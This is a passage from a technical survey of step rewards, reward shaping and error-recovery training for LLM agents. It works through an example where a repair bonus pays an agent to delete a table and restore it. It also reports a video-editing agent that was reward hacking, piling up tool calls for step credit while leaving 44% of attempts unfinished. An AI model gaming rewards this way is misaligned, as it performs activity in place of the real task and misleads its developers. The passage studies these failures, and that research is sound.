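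| Judge that marks every error | A model reads the attempt | Error | No mark |
| Monte Carlo, 8 continuations | 160 continuations | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| AgentPRM's progress | A trained model scores each step | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| GiGPO's step advantage | No extra runs or models | Depends on other visits to the state | Zero without another visit to the state |
| Progress advantage | Two versions of the model score the text | Negative if training made it rarer | Positive if training made it more common |
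| FAULT | The agent writes three diagnoses | Penalty | No penalty if the diagnosis is right |

### Rewarding repairs without rewarding errors

If each step is rewarded by how much it changes the chance of success, the agent gets −0.4 for deleting the table and +0.3 for restoring it. That is a net loss of 0.1, so the agent can't gain reward by deleting the table in order to restore it.

Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every repair to the final reward of 1 or 0, with no penalty for the error. An agent that makes no error has an expected reward of 0.6. An agent that deletes the table and restores it has an expected reward of 0.8, of which 0.3 is the bonus. If the restoration sometimes fails, and failure leaves a 0.2 chance of success, the deliberate error still gives a higher expected reward whenever the restoration works more than two times in three. If the agent can repeat the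 deletion and repair without further lowering its chance of success, five rounds add 1.5 in bonuses, more than the final reward for success. Lin and colleagues gave their video agent a bonus for corrected answers, which carries a similar risk.

The problem is older than language models. In slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) recounts how an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away.

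Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards safely. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ must be

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Then the best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it. They also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

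With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial potential, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero once the attempt ends, the agent's total reward is its final reward minus the initial potential. In the shop, that is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail, however many errors and repairs the agent made.

The potential must be zero at the end for this to work. Suppose the agent fails but gets a scoring model to estimate its chance of success at 0.9, and the developer leaves that value in place. The agent's total is then 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, although it failed. Leaving out γ when the task discounts rewards would also let the agent gain reward by going in circles. With γ = 0.95, moving from 0.2 to 0.6 would add 0.4, and moving back would subtract only 0.38 after discounting.

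The potential doesn't have to be accurate. The standard proofs assume that it stays fixed, but an agent's chance of success changes as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of its future reward as the potential. Its convergence proofs cover the tabular setting, where the agent stores a separate value for every state, and a language model can't do that.

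The guarantee also depends on how the training method uses the rewards. If GRPO gives every step the attempt's total reward, the shaping has no effect, because it lowers every total in the group by the same 0.6. If each step is instead scored by the sum of the rewards from that point on, the error state's potential of 0.2 is subtracted as a baseline. The restoration then scores 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 in a passing attempt and −0.2 in a failing one, an average of +0.3.

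A developer can also credit each step only with its own change in score, so the restoration gets +0.3 whether the attempt passes or fails. This removes the noise from later steps but gives up the guarantee, because the agent no longer learns from the total. If the scoring model mistakes an empty backup for a real one, the agent gets +0.3 for a repair that fixed nothing and keeps that credit when the attempt later fails.

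## Training with step rewards compared with outcome rewards alone

A scoring model does little harm by crediting an empty repair once. But training makes credited behaviour more likely, so over thousands of attempts the agent can learn to make empty repairs habitually. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they trained their video-editing agent with and without step rewards.

### Four kinds of film editing

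Every run started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The 797 tasks came from films and their released trailers, and the 81 tasks from six of the films were kept for testing. In Content Selection, the agent picks the shots a trailer should use. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order, and in Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, the longest job, it adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the video. An attempt can take up to 100 turns.

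A program grades the first two types against the released trailer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model grades Fine Cut, and Rough Cut gets a mixture of both kinds of grading.

Each run had 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. One run used GRPO with the outcome reward alone. In two others, a different Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also rated every turn −1, 0 or +1. It did so three times, and the average became the turn's step score. The advantage of turn *t* in attempt *i* was then

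$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where *r* is the step score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn number across attempts at the task. The weight λ stayed at 0.5 throughout one run. In the other it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Attempts that hit a limit |
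|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Constant step reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step reward phased out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

(The figure of 0.46 follows from that run's overall score and its other three scores.)

The constant step reward did worse than the outcome reward alone on everything except Fine Cut. The phased-out version had the best overall score, but nearly nine tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, and it was marginally behind on Content Selection and Rough Cut. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model four times on every task, which reduces the noise in the scores, but they trained each version only once.

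### Rising step scores and unfinished work

Under the constant weight, the step scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell after update 30. By the end of training, the agent made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under the outcome reward alone. Rough Cut tasks took it 85 turns, while the outcome-trained agent needed 38. In 44% of attempts, the agent hit a limit on turns or text before finishing. This is reward hacking, since the agent was collecting step rewards for activity that no longer helped it deliver a video.

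Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused habits that had helped it early in training. The judge's rules make this plausible. A turn earns +1 if it produces new relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit. Routine file operations earn 0, and a valid output file earns nothing by itself, so looking at the footage again can score higher than submitting the work.

Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight attempts inspect new frames and score +1, while two write out their final answer and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each finishing turn gets −1.62 from the step scores, or −0.81 after multiplying by λ. If one of those two attempts has an outcome advantage of +0.5, the total for its finishing turn is still −0.31, so training would discourage the agent from finishing an attempt that turned out well.

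Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse by magnifying small differences in score once most turns score highly. If seven of eight attempts score +1 at some turn and the eighth scores 0.67 because one of the judge's three votes was neutral, the eighth attempt's step advantage at that turn is −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. This can easily outweigh the result of the whole attempt.

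An agent could not gain reward by breaking something and fixing it. An observed error scored −1 and a verified correction scored +1, giving the same total as two routine turns. Inspection had no such offsetting penalty, and the judge penalised repetition only when the same command produced the same output three turns in a row.

The agent kept much of what it had learned from the step reward after that reward was phased out. The untrained agent viewed no images in 7.4% of its attempts. After the phased-out training, it viewed images in every attempt and received 130 per attempt, compared with 84 after outcome-only training. From update 30 onwards, the reward depended only on the result, and a missing output file scored zero, so an attempt that ran out of turns now scored lower than one that finished. Attempts averaged 57 turns, compared with 82 when the step reward's weight was held constant.

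The remedy warrants caution for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase out the step reward after seeing the curves from the run that went wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to guess the timing or go through a similar failure first. The step scores also came from another capable model, which was not used in the outcome-only run, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than from a better division of the final reward.

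It is also uncertain why Fine Cut benefited most. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43–55% good and 9–12% bad on the other task types. When an attempt mixes good and bad turns this much, a single grade is a poor guide to which turns were good, so the larger benefit fits the theory of credit assignment. But Fine Cut also needs different tools and has a different grader, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

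More detailed feedback did not help by itself. In two further runs, a frozen copy of the model was given extra information and supplied a target for every token the agent wrote. When the copy was given reference answers, the agent scored 0.277 overall, slightly below the untrained model. When it was given suggestions for each turn, the agent's score fell to 0.044. These runs used one attempt per task, while the others used eight, so the agent had less experience to learn from.

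The study measured the quality of the finished edit, not recovery. Self-correction phrases appeared in 36% of turns after the phased-out training and 19% after outcome-only training, but these figures include corrections that fixed nothing.

### Exact step values under tight turn limits

Zhu and colleagues found that their outcome-trained agents lost their advantage when limited to a quarter of their turns, and tested whether step signals would restore it. On FrozenLake, the grid-crossing task, they used the exact value of each move as a step reward. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each action from 0 to 10.

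The same test included GiGPO and PPO, but both derive their step credit from the final reward alone. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in eight attempts with a quarter of the usual turns.

| Training | FrozenLake, 4B | FrozenLake, 8B | BFCL, 4B | BFCL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 34.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 31.9% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 34.6% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
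| PPO | 38.5% | 40.4% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6% | 40.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

On FrozenLake, the exact values and GiGPO both made performance steadier across turn limits. GiGPO's lead over GRPO was 9.7 points with the smaller model and 2.7 with the larger one. With all 70 moves available, the larger GiGPO agent scored 71.5%, below the GRPO agent's 78.0%.

BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, has no exact step values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GiGPO and PPO performed much like GRPO on it under tight limits. This slightly understates PPO's result. With the larger model, PPO solved 7.0% of tasks and GRPO solved 3.8%, although both numbers are small. Using ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong judge, in place of exact values did not help consistently either.

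The grid probably suits these methods. An agent crossing a small map repeatedly returns to the same squares, which gives GiGPO many actions to compare, and the value of a square is easy for PPO's second model to learn. Exact values are available only because the program already has the best route, and a developer with such a program has little need to train an agent.

BudgetMix, in the last row of the table, uses only the final reward. It roughly matched GiGPO and PPO on FrozenLake with the smaller model, and beat both on BFCL. On DeepCoder-MT, the programming task, it raised the larger model's score under the tightest limit from 31.5% to 45.5%, while GiGPO scored 28.7%. Much of the weakness under tight limits therefore came from training with generous ones, and training on the final reward alone could correct it. These figures all measure task success, so they don't show whether exact step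 values made the agents better or worse at repairing errors.

### A robot that has to undo its mistakes

Only one of these comparisons measured recovery itself. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to direct a simulated robot arm. The model receives an image of the workspace and chooses whether to pick up an object, place it, return the arm to its home position or stop.

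Their test includes 501 situations that begin just after an error. An object is in the wrong place in a third of them, the arm blocks the camera's view in another third, and an object or container the task needs is missing in the last third. The recovery rate is the share of these errors that the agent corrects. A stricter measure also requires the agent to finish the rest of the task without further errors.

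For picking and placing, the main step reward is the change in a score that a program computes from the state of the simulator:

$$q(s) = \text{progress}(s) - \text{penalty}(s)$$

Undoing a wrong placement therefore restores exactly the reward lost by making it. The full method adds an outcome reward and a reward for locating objects correctly, and it compares each turn only with turns that used the same kind of action. It also makes the advantage of a pick or placement negative if the action failed to improve the state.

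| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Recovery rate | Recovered and finished without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 8.6% |
| Full method | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Without the action reward | 57.7% | 12.6% |
| Without penalties for errors | 57.1% | 7.8% |
| GRPO with credit for each turn | 59.3% | 11.2% |
| GRPO with credit for each attempt | 49.7% | 5.0% |
| Full method without error states in training | 39.1% | 11.6% |

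Assigning credit in GRPO to individual turns instead of whole attempts raised the recovery rate by nearly 10 points. Sampling noise is about 2 points on each rate, so the choice of test situations is unlikely to explain the gap. However, this isn't a pure comparison of step and outcome rewards, because a method that gives one advantage to a whole attempt can still calculate that advantage by adding up step rewards.

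The benefit also depended on the kind of error. With credit for each turn, the GRPO agent corrected 46% of misplaced objects, compared with 24% when credit went to whole attempts. When something was missing, its rate was lower with credit for each turn (49%) than with credit for whole attempts (65%). The full method did not have this drop, but about 70% of its improvement over supervised fine-tuning came from blocked views, which the agent can fix with one action, moving the arm out of the way.

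Removing the action reward is a closer test of what step feedback contributes, and it lowered recovery by 7.8 points. That may understate the contribution, because the rule that forces some advantages below zero relies on the same program as the action reward. Leaving error states out of reinforcement learning lowered recovery more, by 26.4 points. The agent then recovered less often than it had before reinforcement learning, even though it still received every step reward.

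Incomplete step scores can be worse than none. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties but still rewarded progress, a careless action could earn credit if it moved the task forward. Across all the test situations, the agent trained this way completed 2.8% of tasks without an error, compared with 10.1% when they removed the action reward altogether and 20.9% with the full method.

### Paying an agent to ask questions

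In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter medical model is given an incomplete simulated case, asks about individual findings and then commits to an action. Its mistake is usually to act too soon. The outcome reward is the value *U* of the action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each of the *n* questions asked.

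The step reward pays for reducing uncertainty. After each answer, the simulator computes how far the entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty about the hidden condition, has fallen. Over a whole conversation these falls add up to the difference between the start and the end, so the training reward is

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

This resembles the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, except that the potential does not return to zero at the end. The agent keeps its reward for whatever it has learned, so the reward can change which policy is best. Murphy and Saenz do not claim otherwise.

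They also include the total in a single reward for the whole conversation. This reward is more informative, but every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

On diagnosis, the only task with three training runs per method, the average test score was 0.285 with the outcome reward alone and 0.313 with the added step reward. Both scores exclude the step reward, and the ranges across runs overlap. The difference was clearer on the 35 moderate-risk cases, where at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score in 38% of cases with the outcome reward alone and 67% with the step reward added. Agents trained with either method asked too few questions, averaging 1.8 and 2.1 per case, respectively. The untrained model asked 2.5, and the best possible policy asks about 3.9. The test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to support any conclusion.

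The appropriate weight λ for the step reward depended on the task. In a second simulation, where the agent sets the dose of an anticoagulant, a useful question lowers the entropy by about 0.33. With λ at 0.03, the step reward for such a question is 0.01, less than the penalty for asking, and the agent asked 1.2 questions per case. With λ at 0.2, the step reward is 0.066, so asking increases the total reward even when no answer could change the dose. The agent then asked 4.1 questions per case, and its test score fell to −0.091, compared with −0.012 under the outcome reward alone. A weight of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to the best policy's 2.8, but the score of −0.036 was still below that of outcome-only training.

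A third simulation, on refilling prescriptions, started from a model that supervised training had already taught to gather information carefully. This model scored 0.195 on high-risk cases. Early in reinforcement learning, the agent with the added step reward still scored 0.205 on these cases, while the outcome-only agent had dropped to −0.007. By the end of training, both had fallen to about 0.04. Average scores over all cases rose during training because both agents learned to spend less on questions.

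These simulations don't measure error recovery, because a wasted question does no damage that the agent would have to undo.

### Two comparisons that change the whole recipe

In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ReasonRAG, their method for training agents that search before answering questions, with Search-R1, an earlier method that trains on the correctness of the final answer. ReasonRAG scores steps by Monte Carlo estimation, but multiplies each continuation's correctness by a discount for every step taken. With a discount of 0.9, a right answer after three steps scores 0.73, and one that takes five steps because of a wrong search and its correction scores 0.59. An agent therefore gets credit for reaching the right answer after correcting a mistake, but less than if it had not needed the correction.

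ReasonRAG did better than Search-R1 on five question-answering benchmarks, using about 5,000 training questions to Search-R1's 90,000. These benchmarks score answers, so they don't directly measure recovery.

The lead over Search-R1 is weak evidence for step rewards as such. Zhang and colleagues scored steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. The smaller model then learned from 13,289 pairs of better and worse next steps using DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on a fixed set of preferences, whereas Search-R1 learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts. The lead could come from GPT-4o's examples, the change of algorithm or the step scores. Comparing the methods by number of questions also leaves out the computation used to explore a tree of alternatives for each question.

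Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, studied a more basic failure. They trained two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 300 function-calling tasks, rewarding only complete success. The performance of one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, dropped abruptly to nearly zero. The model had become far too likely to produce the special markers that open a tool call or end a message. It first inserted them in the middle of ordinary text, and eventually wrote little besides an opening marker immediately followed by an ending one.

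The model still performed fairly steadily when the test used a different format, so it had not forgotten how to use tools. But a collapsed agent can't recover from errors, because it can no longer issue a valid call. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in this model, though the other model, Qwen3-1.7B, could still collapse occasionally.

Alternating the two kinds of training also made it more stable, but worsened results on unfamiliar formats and content. In one version, a language model gave process feedback by writing comments on the strengths and weaknesses of each step, and the agent trained on those comments along with correct solutions to tasks it had always failed. Hao and colleagues report better stability and final performance from the combination. This isn't evidence for step rewards, because the comments were never part of the reward and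 the correct solutions could account for much of the benefit. Hao and colleagues measured task success and the validity of tool calls, but not error recovery.

### Length, accuracy and timing

| Study | Source of step feedback | Measured recovery? | What else differed from outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A judge model | No | Outside judge, longer attempts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Exact values, a judge or the final reward | Not in this test | Algorithm, for GiGPO and PPO |
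| Wang and colleagues | A program that reads the simulator | Yes | Grouping of turns, limits on advantages |
| Murphy and Saenz | Exact fall in uncertainty | No | Little |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeated continuations | No | Stronger model's data, algorithm |
| Hao and colleagues | Written comments | No | Correct solutions, supervised training |

The main evidence that step rewards matter more on long tasks comes from Fine Cut. But the diagnosis agent benefited from step rewards in conversations of about two questions, and ReasonRAG's training examples averaged fewer than three rounds. Length probably matters because long attempts mix more good steps with bad ones, though short attempts can also contain both.

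Accuracy matters more clearly, provided the reward measures the right thing. The fall in entropy was calculated exactly, but rewarding it too heavily made the dosing agent worse. The robot's progress score was correct about what it measured, but it still did harm when used without the penalties. On the grid and with the robot arm, the feedback that worked best came from programs that could detect how an action had changed the agent's progress, including any setback. Most software and office work has no such program, and the available scores are more like the video judge's.

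How long to keep step rewards seems to depend on how accurate they are. The video judge's scores helped for the first 20 updates but did harm when they continued after that. The robot agent kept its step rewards for all 200 updates of reinforcement learning and ended with better recovery and fewer careless errors. A developer who uses a judge's ratings therefore has good reason to reduce their weight once the agent has learned the basic habits, and to watch the share of unfinished attempts while doing so. Phasing out step rewards may not suit every task. In the prescription simulation, the final reward pushed the agent to stop asking questions, and removing the step reward would have left nothing to oppose that pressure.

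## Training from failed states while keeping the final reward

A developer who lacks accurate step scores can keep the reward unchanged and change the situations the agent practises in. In Wang and colleagues' robot experiment, leaving error states out of training harmed recovery more than removing the action reward did.

### Why agents should practise on their own mistakes

An agent trained to imitate an expert sees only the states the expert reaches. Its first mistake can take it into a state its training never covered, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

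Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. On average, it will get about 2 steps wrong in a 20-step task and 114 in a 200-step task. If it could return to familiar states immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this problem with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, and an expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action. The learner then trains on these labels and all earlier ones. The cycle repeats because an improved learner reaches different states. In the shop example, the expert would see the error message about the missing column and give a request for the column names as the right next action.

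DAgger needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, which takes a lot of work when the state includes a long history. Methods for language models often replace the expert with a grade for what the model does next.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early attempt to train self-correction in this way. The model answers a mathematics or coding problem, is told to correct its answer, and tries again. Training the model to imitate recorded corrections worked poorly, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from the model's own. SCoRe therefore applies reinforcement learning to the model's own pairs of answers, with a bonus when the second answer improves on the first. Unlike an agent with tools, the model gets no new evidence between the two answers.

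Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to tool calls in *Failure makes the agent stronger*. They prepared the mistakes in advance, taking correct sequences of calls and breaking one call in each, for example by choosing another tool or corrupting the arguments. A language model supplied the error message, and the agent learned to write a diagnosis and a corrected call. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 16.25% to 20.75%.

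Those figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show that practising on errors works better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward also scored the written diagnosis against a reference. Prepared errors only partly solve the problem DAgger addresses, because the agent may rarely make those mistakes itself.

### Branching from a failed call

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, train on mistakes that the model is currently making. Their method, Fission-GRPO, has five steps:

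1. The model makes eight attempts at a query, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. A program finds every attempt that has an invalid format or doesn't fully match the correct call.
3. The program appends an error message to each failed attempt. Fixed rules supply the message for format errors, and a second model, the error simulator, writes the others.
4. The model makes a group of new attempts that all start from the same query, failed call and error message.
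5. GRPO compares these new attempts only with each other and updates the model again.

The method uses the newest failures first, so that the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

In the shop, eight new attempts would start from the failed query on "amount". Some might request the column names while others repeat the query, which allows a direct comparison of responses to the same error.

Branching from the error state addresses two weaknesses of ordinary GRPO. In the earlier example with a good repair and a useless retry, only one attempt in eight reached the error state. If every attempt starts there, the average push towards the repair is eight times as large. The group's average also estimates the pass rate from the error state instead of from the start of the task, which reduces noise. Together, these changes cut the experience needed from about 480 attempts to roughly 30, plus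 the attempts needed to reach the error. The model still learns nothing from branching if it never tries the repair, but a helpful error message can make it more likely to try it.

The reward uses the same formula for first attempts and repairs, combining scores for format, correctness and length. Half of the correctness score depends on choosing the right function and half on how closely the arguments match, so a call with the right function and half-right arguments gets 0.75 out of 1 for correctness. The GRPO baseline uses the same reward, so its calls can receive different rewards even when every call in a group is wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much branching would add with a pass-or-fail reward.

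Each training attempt also covers a single decision, because Zhang and colleagues cut reference conversations into separate decisions and grade the model's call against the correct call. Fission-GRPO doesn't change when this reward is given, but the reward is closer to a step score than to a grade for a long task.

### The gain in recovery

Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as the chance that an agent succeeds at a task after at least one execution error. For Qwen3-8B on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Fission-GRPO raised this rate by an average of 5.7 points over GRPO. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

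The error-free success rate rose by 1.75 points. If that rate is a share of all tasks, recoveries account for a little over half of the 4-point gain in accuracy. The two agents made errors on different tasks, so their recovery rates aren't based on the same situations.

In one example of better recovery, the agent had moved a log file into an archive folder and then had to search it. The GRPO agent looked in the wrong place, guessed a path, and finally passed an argument that the command did not support. The Fission-GRPO agent searched for the file, changed to the right folder, and completed the task.

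To see how much the error messages contributed, Zhang and colleagues replaced them all with the same general warning to check the format, function name and parameters.

| Model | GRPO | Branching with a fixed message | Branching with specific messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Branching with the fixed message produced about a fifth to a third of the full gain. With 800 test tasks, the larger models' scores have sampling noise of about 1.7 points, so each of these small gains could be due to chance, although all three are positive.

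Most of the benefit therefore depended on specific error messages, and the simulator that wrote them had access to the correct call. Its instructions forbid giving away the answer, and annotators judged 96 of 100 sampled messages free of leaks. But the paper's example of an acceptable message states that the parameter "status" expects the value "OPEN", which gives the model the exact value to write. Some real tools return errors this helpful, but many don't.

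Branching also adds updates, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number and size of updates. After 432 updates, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and GRPO scored 41.75%. After 312, the scores were 46.12% and 43.75%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. However, these runs used the specific messages, so it remains uncertain how much branching helps without the simulator's information.

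The method also needs no real environment during training, because the failed call and its message are just text in the model's history. This works well for calls that fail without changing anything. But if the agent has deleted a table, the developer needs a copy of the damaged database to start each new attempt from.

### Practising with fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues developed BudgetMix after finding that outcome-trained agents lost their advantage under tight turn limits. It also keeps the final reward but changes the training conditions. Each group of attempts gets a random turn limit, from 10% to 100% of the usual limit in steps of 10%. The agent sees how many turns remain, and an attempt that runs out of turns before finishing gets zero reward.

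The usual limit on DeepCoder-MT is 10 turns, but in about one group in ten the agent gets only one submission. It then can't use test results to fix its program, so it has to get the program right the first time. This restores the incentive to give good first answers, which generous turn limits weaken.

Zhu and colleagues combined BudgetMix with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over the same three methods with a fixed limit. As before, a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

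| Task | 4B, a quarter of the turns | 4B, all turns | 8B, a quarter of the turns | 8B, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | +7.9 | +1.1 | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | +7.8 | +1.6 | +13.2 | +1.1 |
| BFCL | +5.7 | +1.1 | +5.7 | +1.5 |
| InterCode-SQL | +5.0 | +1.0 | +7.2 | +1.6 |

When agents could use all their turns, BudgetMix was ahead in 22 of the 24 individual comparisons, mostly by 2 points or less, so practising under tight turn limits didn't make them worse on longer attempts. On DeepCoder-MT, it also largely prevented the decline in single-action quality that Zhu and colleagues saw in ordinary training.

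These results don't measure how well the agent recovers from a given error. An agent trained with fewer turns gets less practice at repair, so BudgetMix could weaken that skill, though the results with all turns available show no sign of this. BudgetMix's clearest benefit is that the agent depends less on repairs when it has few turns to make them.

### Imitating the repair but not the mistake

Supervised training can also use failed states. The model receives no reward during training, but the final grade can determine which attempts the model imitates.

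Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, did this for agents that analyse satellite data by writing Python code. The teacher, a medium-sized open model, attempted 12 training tasks, received hints based on its failures, and tried again. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, including those with errors along the way.

A model that imitated these attempts in full would learn the errors as well as the repairs. Ouyang and colleagues therefore left the faulty turns out of the training loss:

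$$L = -\sum_t m_t \sum_k \log P(a_{t,k} \mid \text{history})$$

Here *a*ₜ,ₖ is token *k* of the action at turn *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 if that action caused an error and 1 otherwise. The faulty action and its error message remain in the history. In the shop, the model would learn to request the column names after seeing the failed query, but not to write that query. Resample on Correct would probably discard the whole attempt.

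The mask covers only errors that the environment can detect, such as a crash or a broken rule. If the shop agent first counted cents as euros and then corrected itself, the mask would miss the faulty first query, and the model would learn to imitate the mistake along with the correction.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the agents on 176 other tasks, in a mode that required the agents to plan their own work. Supervised training raised accuracy from 31.8% to 41.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 19.3% to 46.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. These gains reflect the new examples as well as the mask. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 65.9% and 61.4%, but that stage added rewards for partial progress and penalties for errors, so its gains aren't evidence for using the final reward alone.

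### Errors that stay hidden

A failed tool call is obvious right away, but many errors in longer tasks are not. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied computer-use agents that carry a mistake through several applications. In the 619 failed runs it labelled, the median delay between the mistake and its first clear sign was 17 steps, counting only runs where such a sign appeared.

They built the tasks by using the output of one job as the input to another, and recorded the correct value at every step. This let them trace each failure to its root cause, the earliest action that ruined the task and that the agent never undid. They then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and had an agent continue from there.

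To produce training examples, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hints about the error. The first of three hints identified the faulty step, and the later two added the conflicting evidence and the affected data. The model had up to eight attempts with each hint, and then a teacher model had one attempt. The first continuation to pass the task's final check became a training example, with the hint removed.

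The resulting dataset, CUA-Recovery-Train, contains 8,577 examples from 377 tasks. As with masking, the mistake appears only in the history, and the model learns to produce the continuation. Because the model isn't warned about the mistake, it has to learn to notice it as well as repair it.

This resembles one round of DAgger, with hints and a final check replacing the expert. But the dataset is fixed and includes failures from other agents. As the model improves, its own mistakes may become less like those it trained on.

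### Noticing an error and repairing it

Hu and colleagues tested the two abilities separately on 2,250 states from 100 other tasks. They counted an agent as aware if it acknowledged a problem in the previous work early in its reasoning after the takeover, even if it didn't identify the exact mistake. They also checked whether the agent completed the task.

Six agents took over from their own failures. None noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any takeover point. With three runs per task, none succeeded at least once on more than 25.5% of the tasks. Even when agents noticed a problem, their runs succeeded only 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 12.2% when they didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged data unchanged or corrected only some of the consequences.

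General ability didn't guarantee that a model would detect its errors either. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks on MyPCBench, the benchmark the workflows came from, but detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its failed runs.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately on recovery examples and on ordinary successes, using the same workflows and the same amount of text, to test whether the model would learn more from the recovery examples. The first three columns of results are averages over takeover points in the untrained model's own failures.

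| Training examples | Noticed the error | Requirements met | Task completed in three runs | MyPCBench from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Recovery examples produced most of the improvement in noticing errors. Training on successful runs produced only a quarter of that improvement, but about half of the gain in requirements met. Complete repair remained rare with either kind of data. When the model took control 20 or more steps after the root cause, it noticed about 30% of the errors but completed none of the tasks.

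The improvement from a clean start is more surprising. The agent may have learned to repair mistakes it makes in ordinary runs, or to check its work more often. Or the hints may have led to successful work on harder parts of the tasks, which the ordinary successes covered less well. The comparison controls for the amount of text but not for this difference in content.

The skill also transferred to some other agents' failures. When the trained model took over immediately after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it completed 16.6% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. This advantage disappeared when the trained model took over later.

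### Choosing where to resume

An agent that starts after an error practices repairing it, while one that starts just before the error gets another chance to avoid it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting point matters at test time, without training the agent. They took desktop tasks that the EvoCUA-32B model had failed and used a language model to locate the first error. They then restored the computer to an earlier state and let the agent try up to five times.

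They compared a complete restart with returning to the step before the error, a random earlier step, or a step that a language model chose. All three return points beat a complete restart, especially when the agent had few tries.

The 20-step calculation helps explain this. With a 5% chance of a fatal error per step, an agent that starts over succeeds 36% of the time, while one with five steps left succeeds 77% of the time. With five tries each, their chances of succeeding at least once are 89% and 99.9%. Returning to a later state preserves correct work, but repeatedly starting over eventually makes up much of the difference.

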